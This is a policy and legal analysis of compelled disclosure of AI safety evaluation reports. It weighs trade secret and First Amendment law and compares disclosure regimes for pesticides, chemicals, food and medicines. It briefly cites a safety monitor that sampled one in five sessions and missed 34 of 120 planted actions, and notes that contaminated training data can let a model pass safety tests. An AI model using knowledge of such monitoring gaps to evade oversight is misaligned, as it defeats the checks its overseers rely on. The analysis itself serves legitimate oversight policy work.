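Anthropic has also drafted a bill that, according to press reports summarised in Neely (2026), *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model posing an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company had not published the full text by late October, so it is unclear whether the bill would require developers to publish any results. Neely credits the company with proposing a test that courts can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

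Other proposals would also have developers send the details to officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) recommends that developers confidentially tell the federal government how far they have automated their own research, and that accredited private verifiers check compliance under government supervision. Confidential filing has an advantage because developers have less reason to withhold information from a regulator than from competitors. But outside researchers could not challenge the regulator's reading of the evidence.

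A federal testing duty might also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would therefore produce few results to publish.

President Trump could veto a bill based on any of these ideas. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

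### Conditions on public money

A government can also set terms as a customer or funder, without regulation, which is much closer to how Plan S works. An agency could buy only models whose developers had deposited their evaluation reports, and require the full text, an open licence and publication by the date of sale.

A procurement condition would bind developers that want to sell to governments. A company with large sales to businesses and consumers could decline the contract, particularly if it expected publishing a bad result to cost it more than the contract was worth. Chinese developers that don't sell to Western governments would be unaffected. A developer might also offer the government an older model with flattering results, so the condition would have to cover every model the company sells.

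One small agency would have little leverage to make a developer accept a deposit clause. If many agencies used the same clause, a developer that refused it would lose most of its sales to the public sector. When an agency buys a model through a cloud provider, the clause would also have to bind the company that trained the model.

Federal contracts can also limit disclosure. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a contract that required certain test results to stay secret would prevail over the developer's duty under state law to publish them. Plan S funders, by contrast, want open-access requirements to prevail over conflicting contracts.

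Funders could attach all three Plan S requirements to research grants with almost no legal difficulty, since they already impose them on papers. These conditions would bind universities, nonprofit evaluators and perhaps some start-ups. The largest developers pay for their own research and could avoid the conditions by not applying for grants. Grant conditions would therefore produce more open evaluations of AI models, but few from the companies with the most dangerous models.

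Public computing time falls between the two, because smaller developers can't always afford to train a model. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027 and must recommend who may use the cluster and on what terms, so those terms could include a deposit condition from the start. But this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

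CalCompute would mostly attract academics and young companies, because large developers have their own data centres or rent space in someone else's. The condition could still bind a company that later grew large if it applied to the model and not just to the period of support. Suppose a start-up trains a model on CalCompute in 2029 and sells versions of it in 2031, when it has private investors and its own computers. The 2029 terms could require it to deposit every safety evaluation of that model and its successors. Investors might dislike this, and a start-up that could rent computers privately might do so to avoid the condition, but one with no other way to train its model would probably accept.

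## What trade secret law protects in an evaluation report

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited trade secrets as a reason for wanting control over outside evaluators' reports. No court appears to have ruled on which parts of an evaluation report qualify as trade secrets, so a developer can make broad claims with little risk of being contradicted. But general trade secret law gives a fair idea of which claims would succeed.

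### The legal test

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. California's definition is similar. In the European Union, Directive 2016/943 protects information that is not generally known or easily available to people who work with that kind of information, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

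Almost any kind of information can meet these tests. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) mentions system prompts, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability could qualify. No official examines trade secrets in advance, as happens with patent applications. Often a court decides whether information qualifies only after somebody sues, and until then a company has a strong incentive to treat anything arguable as secret.

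Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it. A developer can still share the secret with an evaluator who promises confidentiality. Copyright, by contrast, survives publication, so a biologist who publishes a paper under CC BY still owns the copyright and can object if somebody copies the paper without credit.

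Rights retention works because an author and a publisher can both use the same manuscript, and ending a journal's embargo costs the publisher some income at most. But a trade secret is lost once the public is free to read it, so a rule that makes a developer publish its secret destroys that property altogether.

### Which parts of a report would qualify

Specific "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, are easier to claim as secrets than general descriptions, Hattingh notes, because a competitor can use them directly. Applying that idea to the usual contents of an evaluation report gives roughly these results:

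| Part of the report | Secrecy claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score of a released model | Weak | It says little about how to build the model, and outsiders can often run a similar test |
| Danger threshold | Weak | Many developers already publish theirs |
| Test method | None for a public test, strong for a new one | A rival could adopt a new method without paying to develop it |
| Prompting technique | Fairly strong if new | It may help a rival get more out of its own model |
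| Training details | Strong if specific | They are close to a recipe |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Strong until release | They show rivals what is possible and where to invest |
| Safeguard design | Strong for working details, weak for a general description | A rival could copy the details |
| Incident logs | Mixed | Logs may describe internal systems, but the fact that an incident happened rarely helps a rival |

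An evaluation result is most valuable as a secret before the model is released. Suppose a developer finds in March that its new model can run a week-long software project without help, and releases the model in June. A competitor would learn something valuable from the result in March, but by June any customer can see what the model does. A rule that requires publication by release, as California's does, therefore requires disclosure when much of the secret's value is about to disappear anyway. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that the company only uses internally.

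Test methods are a harder case. Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply with a law that exempts trade secrets, leaving readers with a percentage but no way to judge the quality of the test.

Information about a safeguard often includes both kinds. For the monitor that read only one in five sessions and missed 34 of 120 planted actions, the secrecy claim is plausible for the sampling rate. A rival would learn from the 34 misses only that the monitor is poor, which would not help much in building a better one.

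### Results that are merely embarrassing

The developer might reply that the 34 misses are valuable to it because nobody knows about them. Customers might leave if they found out, a competitor might put the number in an advertisement, and an injured person's lawyer might use it in court. The American definition leaves some room for this argument, because a rival that won those customers would profit from the disclosure.

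The US Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide safety data. It said that a trade secret is valuable for the advantage it gives over competitors. If published data reveal a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses money because customers think less of the product, not because the government has taken a trade secret. The footnote concerns claims against the government, which are the claims a deposit law would face. Developers who redact a bad score for fear of lawsuits would have no better argument, since trade secret law does not protect a company from liability.

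European law is less clear on this point. Under the directive's preamble, information has commercial value where its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's interests, including business or financial interests, and a developer could argue that lost sales are such a harm. But the directive does not override EU or national laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest, so it would not prevent a deposit law.

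Some bad news does help competitors. Disclosing that a filter let through 30% of dangerous requests is mostly embarrassing for the developer. But if the report also explains that the developer first trained the filter in two other ways, and that both failed because the model learned to paraphrase, that explanation could save a rival months of work. The developer would have a good case for removing it.

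### When a disclosure law takes property

Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the government may not take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court decided in *Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to get its pesticides registered, and it objected when a 1978 law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use them in considering competitors' applications.

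The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, and the answer depended on when it had submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law said | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing that promised confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The company could mark data as trade secrets, and the agency could not disclose them | Yes, if it broke that promise |
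| From October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose data on stated terms | No |

In the earliest period, Monsanto had no promise to rely on, and its industry had long been under government scrutiny. In the middle period, it relied on an explicit guarantee. From October 1978, it knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

The Court left the whole law in force, although Hattingh says it struck down part. It told Monsanto to seek compensation for any data from the middle period, so a developer that won on the same grounds might get money but still lose its secret.

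Advance notice would matter just as much for AI. Suppose Congress passed a deposit law in 2027 that took effect in January 2028. A developer would know before running a test in March 2028 that it must publish the report. But if the law also covered a test from March 2026, the developer could say it had relied on its right under SB 53 to redact trade secrets. Hattingh warned in September 2025, shortly before SB 53 became law, that unlimited exemptions could create this kind of expectation and make stricter rules harder to introduce later. Legislators could avoid most of the problem by exempting old reports. They would lose relatively little, because developers replace their models often.

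*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that a state can lose in court even if it never promised secrecy. A Massachusetts law would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients if doing so could reduce public health risks. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. According to Hattingh, the court found that Philip Morris reasonably expected secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

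The cases also differ in what the company got in return. Monsanto received a registration, while the lead opinion in *Reilly* did not accept that permission to keep selling cigarettes was a comparable benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court similarly held that a farmer's ordinary sale of raisins is not a special government benefit, and it distinguished raisins from hazardous pesticides. A state defending a deposit law would presumably argue that a model that could help someone make a weapon is more like a hazardous pesticide than like raisins.

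AI developers would also find it harder than Philip Morris did to point to a tradition of secrecy, because their industry is new and many of them already publish system cards. A cigarette recipe can stay in use for decades, whereas each new model needs new tests, which the developer runs knowing the current rules. A test method that the company devised before the law existed would be more like the recipe.

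A more recent decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), favours disclosure. Drug companies challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report their costs, profits and reasons for large price rises. The state posts the reports online but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The court rejected the companies' argument that every use of this exception would be a taking. Judge Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed on this one because Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection.

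Federal trial courts in California must follow *Stolfi* but not *Reilly*. But the drug companies had challenged the exception as a whole, so a company whose particular secret Oregon published might still win. PhRMA (2026), the companies' trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling prevents drug makers from bringing any takings claims over their trade secrets. In June the Court asked for the federal government's view, as Scherer (2026) reported in *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*.

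Oregon's experience also shows how freely companies claim secrecy. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023 the total had passed 10,500. Although the state had been able to override secrecy claims for more than five years, it had not published any of the information. Its lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced this.

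### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

Developers can also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. American courts apply one of three standards. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it, and the government often loses. Commercial speech usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard, from the case *Zauderer*, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial.

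Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is using both constitutional arguments against AB 2013, the California law on training data. The law requires a high-level summary covering 12 topics, such as where the datasets came from and whether they contain personal information. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company as saying that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. The company also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague.

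AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption, and it covers models released since 2022, more than two years before the law was enacted. xAI can therefore argue that it had no notice of the requirement when it built some of its models. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries of their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). If California accepts such general summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose anything valuable.

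On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found the takings claim too abstract. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. On the speech claim, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

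xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the arguments on 18 November. As of 28 November it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his own proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, but the reasoning could affect many later cases. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

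A win for xAI on trade secrets would have little effect on SB 53, which already lets developers redact trade secrets. It would be a bigger problem for a law that required full evaluation reports with no trade secret exemption. A developer challenging such a law would also have a stronger case than xAI, because it could point to a specific method in the report instead of objecting to a general summary.

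A broad ruling on speech would reach further and could undermine SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the courts to lean towards the state. He worries more that companies will repeatedly seek injunctions, which could suspend and restore disclosure laws while models rapidly become more capable.

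If the present approach survives, some parts of an evaluation report will be easier to require than others. The score of a model on sale is a fact about a product, whereas the developer's explanation of why it considers a risk acceptable is closer to an opinion. The majority in *Stolfi* let Oregon require companies to explain their price rises, but Judge Bea would have struck down that requirement and kept several of the purely numerical ones.

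A dispute over climate reporting produced a similar split. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court did not simply separate numbers from opinions, since indirect emissions are also quantities, but developers would still have reason to cite the decision against any duty to predict catastrophic risks.

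They could also argue that safety results are not commercial speech. In *Stolfi* and the AB 2013 case, the judges emphasised that the information would help buyers. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons matters mostly to people who will never buy the model, and a model that the company uses only internally isn't for sale. If a court agreed, the state might face strict scrutiny, though it could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest.

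A law requiring deposit in a state-run repository would probably be easier to defend than AB 2013 or SB 53, which rely on developers' own websites. The Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly approved schemes in which a company files information with the government and the government publishes it, because the company doesn't have to deliver the message itself. partoftheappeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reads the decision as applying strict scrutiny to reports to the government only when they require a political or ideological statement. AB 2013 makes developers post the summary themselves. Judge Bernal treated that as direct disclosure to the public, which gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial.

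### When rivals and readers need the same details

Developers have good reasons to prevent disclosure rather than sue afterwards. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former employees had allegedly taken with them, but in June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). California courts do not assume that people who change jobs will use their old employer's secrets (Mondaq, *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted*). A company whose case survived a motion to dismiss would still have to show that the secret had influenced a rival's model, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes as one of the hardest questions in such cases.

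An evaluator who works inside one developer and then another could easily pass a useful technique from the first to the second, perhaps without meaning to. The first developer might never find out, and would have trouble proving it if it did.

The risk that an evaluator will take a developer's technique to a competitor is a good argument for confidentiality agreements and for a waiting period before the evaluator can work at one. It is a weaker argument for redacting the public report, since the evaluator will remember the technique whether or not the report describes it. To justify a redaction, the developer has to show what a competitor could learn from the text itself. That will be easy for a new training method but difficult for most scores.

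But readers may need the new training method too. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a brief supporting California, in which AI researchers argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, which can conceal "benchmark contamination", the presence of test questions, or something close to them, in that data. A model that has already seen a safety test may pass it and still behave dangerously in a new situation. Readers may therefore need training details, which have one of the strongest secrecy claims in the report, to interpret the score, which has one of the weakest.

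METR's November assessment of Anthropic had the same difficulty. Much of the informative evidence that Anthropic redacted probably met the ordinary legal test for a trade secret, so a reviewer who checked only for false claims of trade secrecy might have restored very little.

Hattingh proposes limiting the exemption. A developer could not redact a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact other secrets, or give readers the information they need in another form. For instance, it might keep its list of datasets private but report how it searched them for the test questions and what it found.

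Under this rule a company might have to publish a better test that it had paid to develop, and competitors could use it for free. The public would usually benefit if they did, but the company would have less reason to invest in the next test. Officials would also have to be willing to reject secrecy claims, and Oregon had not rejected one in more than 10,500 cases. Even a rarely used exception would have some legal value, because a company that knows about it from the start can't reasonably expect its secrets to be safe in every case, as Judge Bea's opinion in *Stolfi* illustrates.

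## How regulators publish companies' safety studies in other industries

Companies that make pesticides, chemicals, food additives and medicines pay for their own safety studies and usually regard them as confidential, so they resemble AI developers more closely than the researchers covered by Plan S do. Lawmakers have still required these companies to hand over their studies and have made much of the material public.

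### Pesticides: competitors can read a study without profiting from it

EPA generally has to register a pesticide before a company can sell it in the United States, and the company has to support its application with safety data. Congress opened most of these data to the public in 1978. The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes available the objectives, methods, results and significance of any test on a registered pesticide, and any information about its effects on people, wildlife or the environment.

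A company can still keep secret its manufacturing and quality-control processes, the identity and proportion of inert ingredients (such as solvents), and the methods for measuring their quantity in a product. EPA may release even these details if it decides disclosure is necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.

The company marks what it considers secret, but EPA decides what stays secret. Before releasing anything the company considers protected, EPA must give it 30 days' notice, and the company can go to court during that time. In its *Pesticide Registration Manual*, EPA tells applicants to put confidential data in a separate attachment at the back of each study. EPA gives each correctly formatted study a permanent number in its archive. A signed statement near the front of the study records whether the laboratory followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of standards for running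 and documenting tests.

Safety data are expensive, and a competitor that could reuse them for free would have an unfair advantage. Another chapter of EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* explains how the law prevents this. Suppose a company submits a study of a new weedkiller in January 2026, and EPA registers the product in January 2028:

| Period | Can a competitor use the study to register its own product? |
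|---|---|
| Until January 2038, ten years after registration | Only with the first company's written permission |
| From then until January 2041, 15 years after submission | Yes, if it offers to pay |
| After January 2041 | Yes, for free |

If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it, and a court can review that decision only for fraud or similar misconduct. If the competitor refuses to pay, EPA can cancel its registration.

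Once EPA has registered the weedkiller, the public can read the study, even while these limits on competitors still apply. The company loses secrecy but keeps most of the study's commercial value, because a toxicology study is worth money mainly as a way to get a product approved, and competitors who read it still can't use it for that.

The exclusive right binds only EPA, however, so a competitor might try to use the same study to win approval abroad. The law therefore bars EPA from knowingly giving the data to companies that make or sell pesticides outside the United States, unless the owner consents. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they won't pass the data to such a company, and EPA records each reader's name and gives it to the owner. The data are therefore much less open than a CC BY paper, which anyone can download anonymously.

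The system was also slow to start. Congress passed the disclosure rules in 1978, but they had hardly come into use by 1982, and the Supreme Court did not decide Monsanto's challenge to them until 1984.

AI developers could share the cost of test methods in a similar way. If a regulator required a test that one developer had paid to design, other developers who used it to comply could owe that developer a share of the cost. This would address the objection that nobody will invest in better tests if competitors can copy them for free. It would do little to protect a training technique described in the same report, because a competitor could use the technique without submitting anything to a regulator, and the owner might never find out.

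### Chemicals: studies lose protection, but nobody has to post them

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers most other industrial chemicals in the United States. The act generally requires EPA to protect the confidential business information it receives, but this protection does not cover health and safety studies of chemicals that are already on sale, or that the company had to test or notify EPA about. A company can still withhold any part of a study that would reveal how it makes or processes a chemical, or the proportions of a mixture.

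A company can sometimes also conceal which chemical a study is about. According to EPA's *Data from health and safety studies*, EPA accepts this confidentiality claim only if the name would reveal a process or the proportions of a mixture, or if readers don't need the name to interpret the study. EPA then uses a generic name. An AI report could similarly describe a private dataset in general terms, as long as readers could still interpret the score.

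TSCA defines a study to include the underlying information, so a company can't satisfy the law with a summary. But EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) lists details that may appear in a report without being part of the study, including the names of the company and its laboratory, internal product codes, personal details of staff and test subjects, and marketing plans. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, sued because it considered EPA's definition of a study too narrow, but lost in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (D.C. Circuit, 2024).

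Most of these exclusions would be harmless in an AI law, but excluding company names would prevent readers from knowing whose results they were reading, as CAICT's anonymisation does.

According to EPA's *Making CBI Claims in TSCA Submissions*, a company that claims confidentiality must certify that it has protected the information and that no other federal law requires its disclosure. The company must also certify that it has reasonable grounds to think that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm and that nobody could readily discover the information by reverse engineering. Knowingly making a false statement in the certification is a crime.

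Most confidentiality claims made under the Toxic Substances Control Act since 2016 lapse after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises companies on the act, reports in its *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) that the first claims began to expire on 22 June 2026. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because hardly anyone would still be using the model by then.

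TSCA's main weakness is that it permits EPA to disclose studies but rarely requires it to. EPA can't cite business confidentiality to refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for a study, but the requester first has to know that the study exists. Europe's secondary publication rights have a similar weakness.

EPA has also withheld studies that the act does not appear to protect. In November 2018 it published a draft evaluation of Pigment Violet 29, a colourant for paints, inks and plastics, and found no unreasonable risk. The companies had claimed all 24 studies behind the draft as confidential, and EPA released only summaries. In *The Trump EPA's latest TSCA gift to the chemical industry is illegal*, Environmental Defense Fund objected that the companies registering the pigment in Europe had prepared those summaries, and that four studies had no summary.

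EPA (2019) released the studies the following March, after the companies had dropped most of their confidentiality claims. Bergeson, a chemicals lawyer, reports that fifteen were released in full and nine with redactions, and says it had been a mistake to claim entire reports as confidential. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former agency staff, still complained in its *Summary of EPN Comments on Review of Recently Released BASF Studies PV29* (2019) that a critical study was heavily redacted.

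EPA reversed its conclusion in 2022, determining that the pigment did present an unreasonable risk, and proposed restrictions in January 2025. The release of the studies may not have caused the reversal, but in 2018 EPA had asked the public to comment on the opposite finding without showing them the evidence.

EPA does reject many secrecy claims once it examines them. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers claims of every kind, not just those in safety studies, and reports 10,693 cases decided by April 2025:

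| EPA's decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every claim it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| Denied every claim it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

Oregon, by contrast, had published none of the information that drug companies claimed as secret. One likely reason for the difference is that EPA must review certain claims within 90 days, while Oregon could leave a claim unchallenged indefinitely. But EPA often misses its deadline. It reported 17,364 cases still under review, although its other totals imply about 7,500.

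### Food: telling the regulator about a study in advance

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) makes it much harder for companies to submit only the safety studies with favorable results. Lawmakers adopted it after a citizens' petition about the weedkiller glyphosate raised concerns over industry-funded studies. It applies to the products that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses, including food additives, genetically modified foods and pesticides.

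When a company commissions or carries out a study to support an application, it must notify EFSA without delay. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the planned completion date. A laboratory in the EU must also notify EFSA of any study a company commissions from it, so the company could hide such a study only if the laboratory failed to report it too.

If the company leaves a notified study out of its application without a valid reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid. The company can reapply with all the studies, but EFSA waits six months before it starts assessing them. A company that relies on a study it never notified faces the same delay.

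Suppose an AI developer under this rule notifies the regulator in March of three tests of whether its new model can help with cyberattacks, then submits only two reports in June. The regulator would immediately ask about the missing report. Under California's law, people outside the company might never learn that the third test took place.

EFSA publishes the studies as soon as it accepts an application as valid, before it has reached any conclusion about safety. The files must be searchable and free to download. A company can ask it to withhold only information on a closed list:

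- the manufacturing process
- commercial links with producers or importers
- sourcing, market shares and business strategy
- the exact composition of the product

Even then, the company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests, and it can't withhold details of the process or composition that are relevant to safety. Laws on particular products add items to the list.

The company submits a complete version of the study and a second version with the disputed passages removed and each deletion marked. EFSA publishes the second version immediately and has ten weeks to decide on the disputed passages. The company then has two weeks to ask for reconsideration, and EFSA has three weeks to answer and must wait another two before publishing. A company that used every step could delay a disputed passage by about 17 weeks, or longer if it went to court, but readers would have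 the rest of the study throughout.

Outsiders can then respond to what they read. EFSA asks the public whether other relevant data exist. When a company plans studies to renew an approval, EFSA also consults the public on their design before the company runs them. The European Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study at public expense in serious controversies. Commissioned studies would be useful for AI too, since METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

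The regulation has two gaps. EFSA publishes information about notified studies only after it receives an application, so a company that abandons a product after a bad result never has to make that result public. And if a company withdraws its application before EFSA rules on confidentiality, the disputed passages stay secret. An AI developer could similarly avoid publishing results about a dangerous model by using it only internally, unless the duty to publish also covered internal use.

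Readers don't receive an open licence either. They must acknowledge that access doesn't entitle them to use the data in breach of intellectual property or data-exclusivity rules. As with American pesticide studies, the public can examine the evidence while the company keeps its commercial rights.

### Medicines and clinical trials

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Under its Policy 0070, companies must justify any redactions they propose, but the agency decides what is commercially confidential. In the policy's first year, commercial redactions affected far less than 1% of the published pages. Readers may not use the reports to seek approval for their own medicines.

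Regulators need enough staff to publish companies' studies. The European Medicines Agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it for new medicines in 2023.

The drug company PTC Therapeutics tried to keep an entire clinical study report secret after someone requested it under the EU's general law on access to documents. In January 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled against the company, holding that the European Medicines Agency did not have to presume such reports were confidential and that a company must explain specifically how releasing a particular passage would harm it. An AI developer that claimed a whole evaluation report as a trade secret would fail the same test.

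A separate US rule requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post summary results on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial's main completion date, although they can get a delay if the product isn't yet approved. The law lets the government impose daily fines and withhold grant money for violations.

A 2020 compliance study in *The Lancet* by DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had reported results on time for fewer than half of the trials that were due, and had reported none for more than a third. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors. The government had yet to fine anyone, and the researchers thought weak enforcement was a likely reason for the poor record. NIH's experience with delayed grant payments supports their explanation.

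The trial rule looks stricter than EFSA's in one respect, because the deadline applies whether or not the company ever seeks approval. But a sponsor that missed the deadline could usually continue its work as before.

### The power to refuse a product

Regulators of pesticides, food and medicines can demand studies because they control whether the product goes on sale. According to the EU's food regulation, making a company prove that its product is safe protects health better than making the authorities prove that it is unsafe. The applicant therefore bears the consequences of a missing study. Under California's AI law, by contrast, the attorney general has to discover that something is missing and go to court.

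| Rule | If the company leaves out required information | Can it sell a new product in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|
| US pesticide registration | EPA can deny the application | No |
| EU food regulation | EFSA treats the application as invalid, and a new assessment waits six months | No |
| EU medicines approval | The application can fail | No |
| US trial reporting | The government can impose fines or withhold grants | Yes, if it has approval |
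| California SB 53 | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Yes |

A six-month delay would probably cost a large AI developer far more than $1 million, since competitors would release new models in that time. A regulator with the power to impose such a delay would seldom have to use it.

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* explains that the agency must review a new industrial chemical's risks before it enters the market. But Pigment Violet 29 was already on sale, so the companies could keep selling it while they argued about the studies. Most AI models that the public uses are also already on the market, so their developers could keep offering them during a similar dispute.

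Approval also makes disclosure easier to defend in an American court, as it did for the data that Monsanto submitted after 1978.

EFSA rejects incomplete applications before it judges a product's safety. Legislators who don't want to let a regulator judge whether a model is safe could copy only this first step. An AI regulator could hold up a release until the developer had filed every required report, then allow it whatever the reports contained. This would be a much smaller power than the one in Amodei's proposals, which would let the government block a model because of its risks. It would guarantee that the evidence was on file, but a developer could still release a dangerous model.

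Either power would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because a developer abroad can post a model online without asking permission, whereas a shipment of pesticide has to pass through customs. A regulator could still act against companies that sell access to such a model within its jurisdiction, but not easily against people who run it on their own computers.

### Standard tests and slower products

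EPA has a list of the data required for each kind of pesticide product, so it can tell whether an application is complete. Studies for EFSA usually follow internationally recognised principles that make results easier to reproduce, and EU inspectors visit laboratories to check that they do. AI has no comparable list of required data. An evaluation's result can depend on how hard the testers try, and developers rarely release enough material for outsiders to repeat their risk tests.

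A disclosure law could take effect before evaluation methods are settled, but the regulator would often have to accept whatever test the developer chose. Publishing the full method would therefore matter even more than it does for pesticides, where experienced readers already know roughly how a standard toxicity study works.

The number of tests is another difficulty. A toxicology study can take months and has a clear beginning and end. AI developers can run automated tests on many versions of a model during training, so requiring a separate notice for each run would overwhelm the regulator. It would make more sense for developers to give notice of a whole programme of tests, stating the versions to be tested and the number of attempts, and then report every result.

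Chemical regulators also work very slowly by AI standards. EPA selected Pigment Violet 29 for evaluation in December 2016 and still had not issued its final restrictions in mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond. The firm also reports that EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions for new chemicals and new uses on 1 June 2026, and that its reviews regularly exceed the 90 days the law allows. If reviews of AI models took as long, a developer could have its next model ready before the regulator finished reviewing the current one.

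This is a stronger objection to full safety reviews than to publication. EFSA posts the studies before it finishes its assessment, and its 17-week confidentiality procedure delays only the disputed passages. An AI regulator could publish the undisputed part of a report on the day of release, though it would need a much faster way to resolve disputes over the rest.

Pigment Violet 29 is also the same molecule today as in 2016, so an old study of it can still be useful. But a developer can change an AI model's safeguards or give it new tools without changing its name, so last month's test may describe a system that nobody can use any more. A permanent number like EPA's would have to identify the exact version tested, including its safeguards and tools, and the developer would need to file new results when any of these changed substantially.

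## Results that could help an attacker or spoil the test

Pesticide and food regulators mainly have to stop competitors from exploiting a company's studies. Some AI evaluations create a more serious problem, because a reader could use them to hurt people.

If a published report reveals a trade secret, the developer bears the loss. The developer can accept that loss in advance, as Monsanto did when it submitted data after 1978, or a court can award it compensation. If a report helps someone release a pathogen or shut down a hospital's computers, the victims had no say in its publication. The developer can't consent on their behalf, and no payment would undo the harm. An open licence adds to the danger because nobody can recall the copies.

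Security can therefore be a reason to stop a developer from publishing even when it wants to. A deposit rule only has to prevent the developer from withholding too much when the concern is trade secrets, but when the concern is security, somebody also has to prevent it from releasing too much.

### Material that could teach an attacker

To find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon, testers need questions on the subject and correct answers to compare with the model's. These questions and answers are usually the most dangerous part of the test material. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, gives examples of information that could be a security risk: details of how to acquire such weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, or little-known facts about specific pathogens. Developers can still meet the standard's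 28 reporting criteria, which include how testers built and graded the test and how people performed for comparison, without publishing such details.

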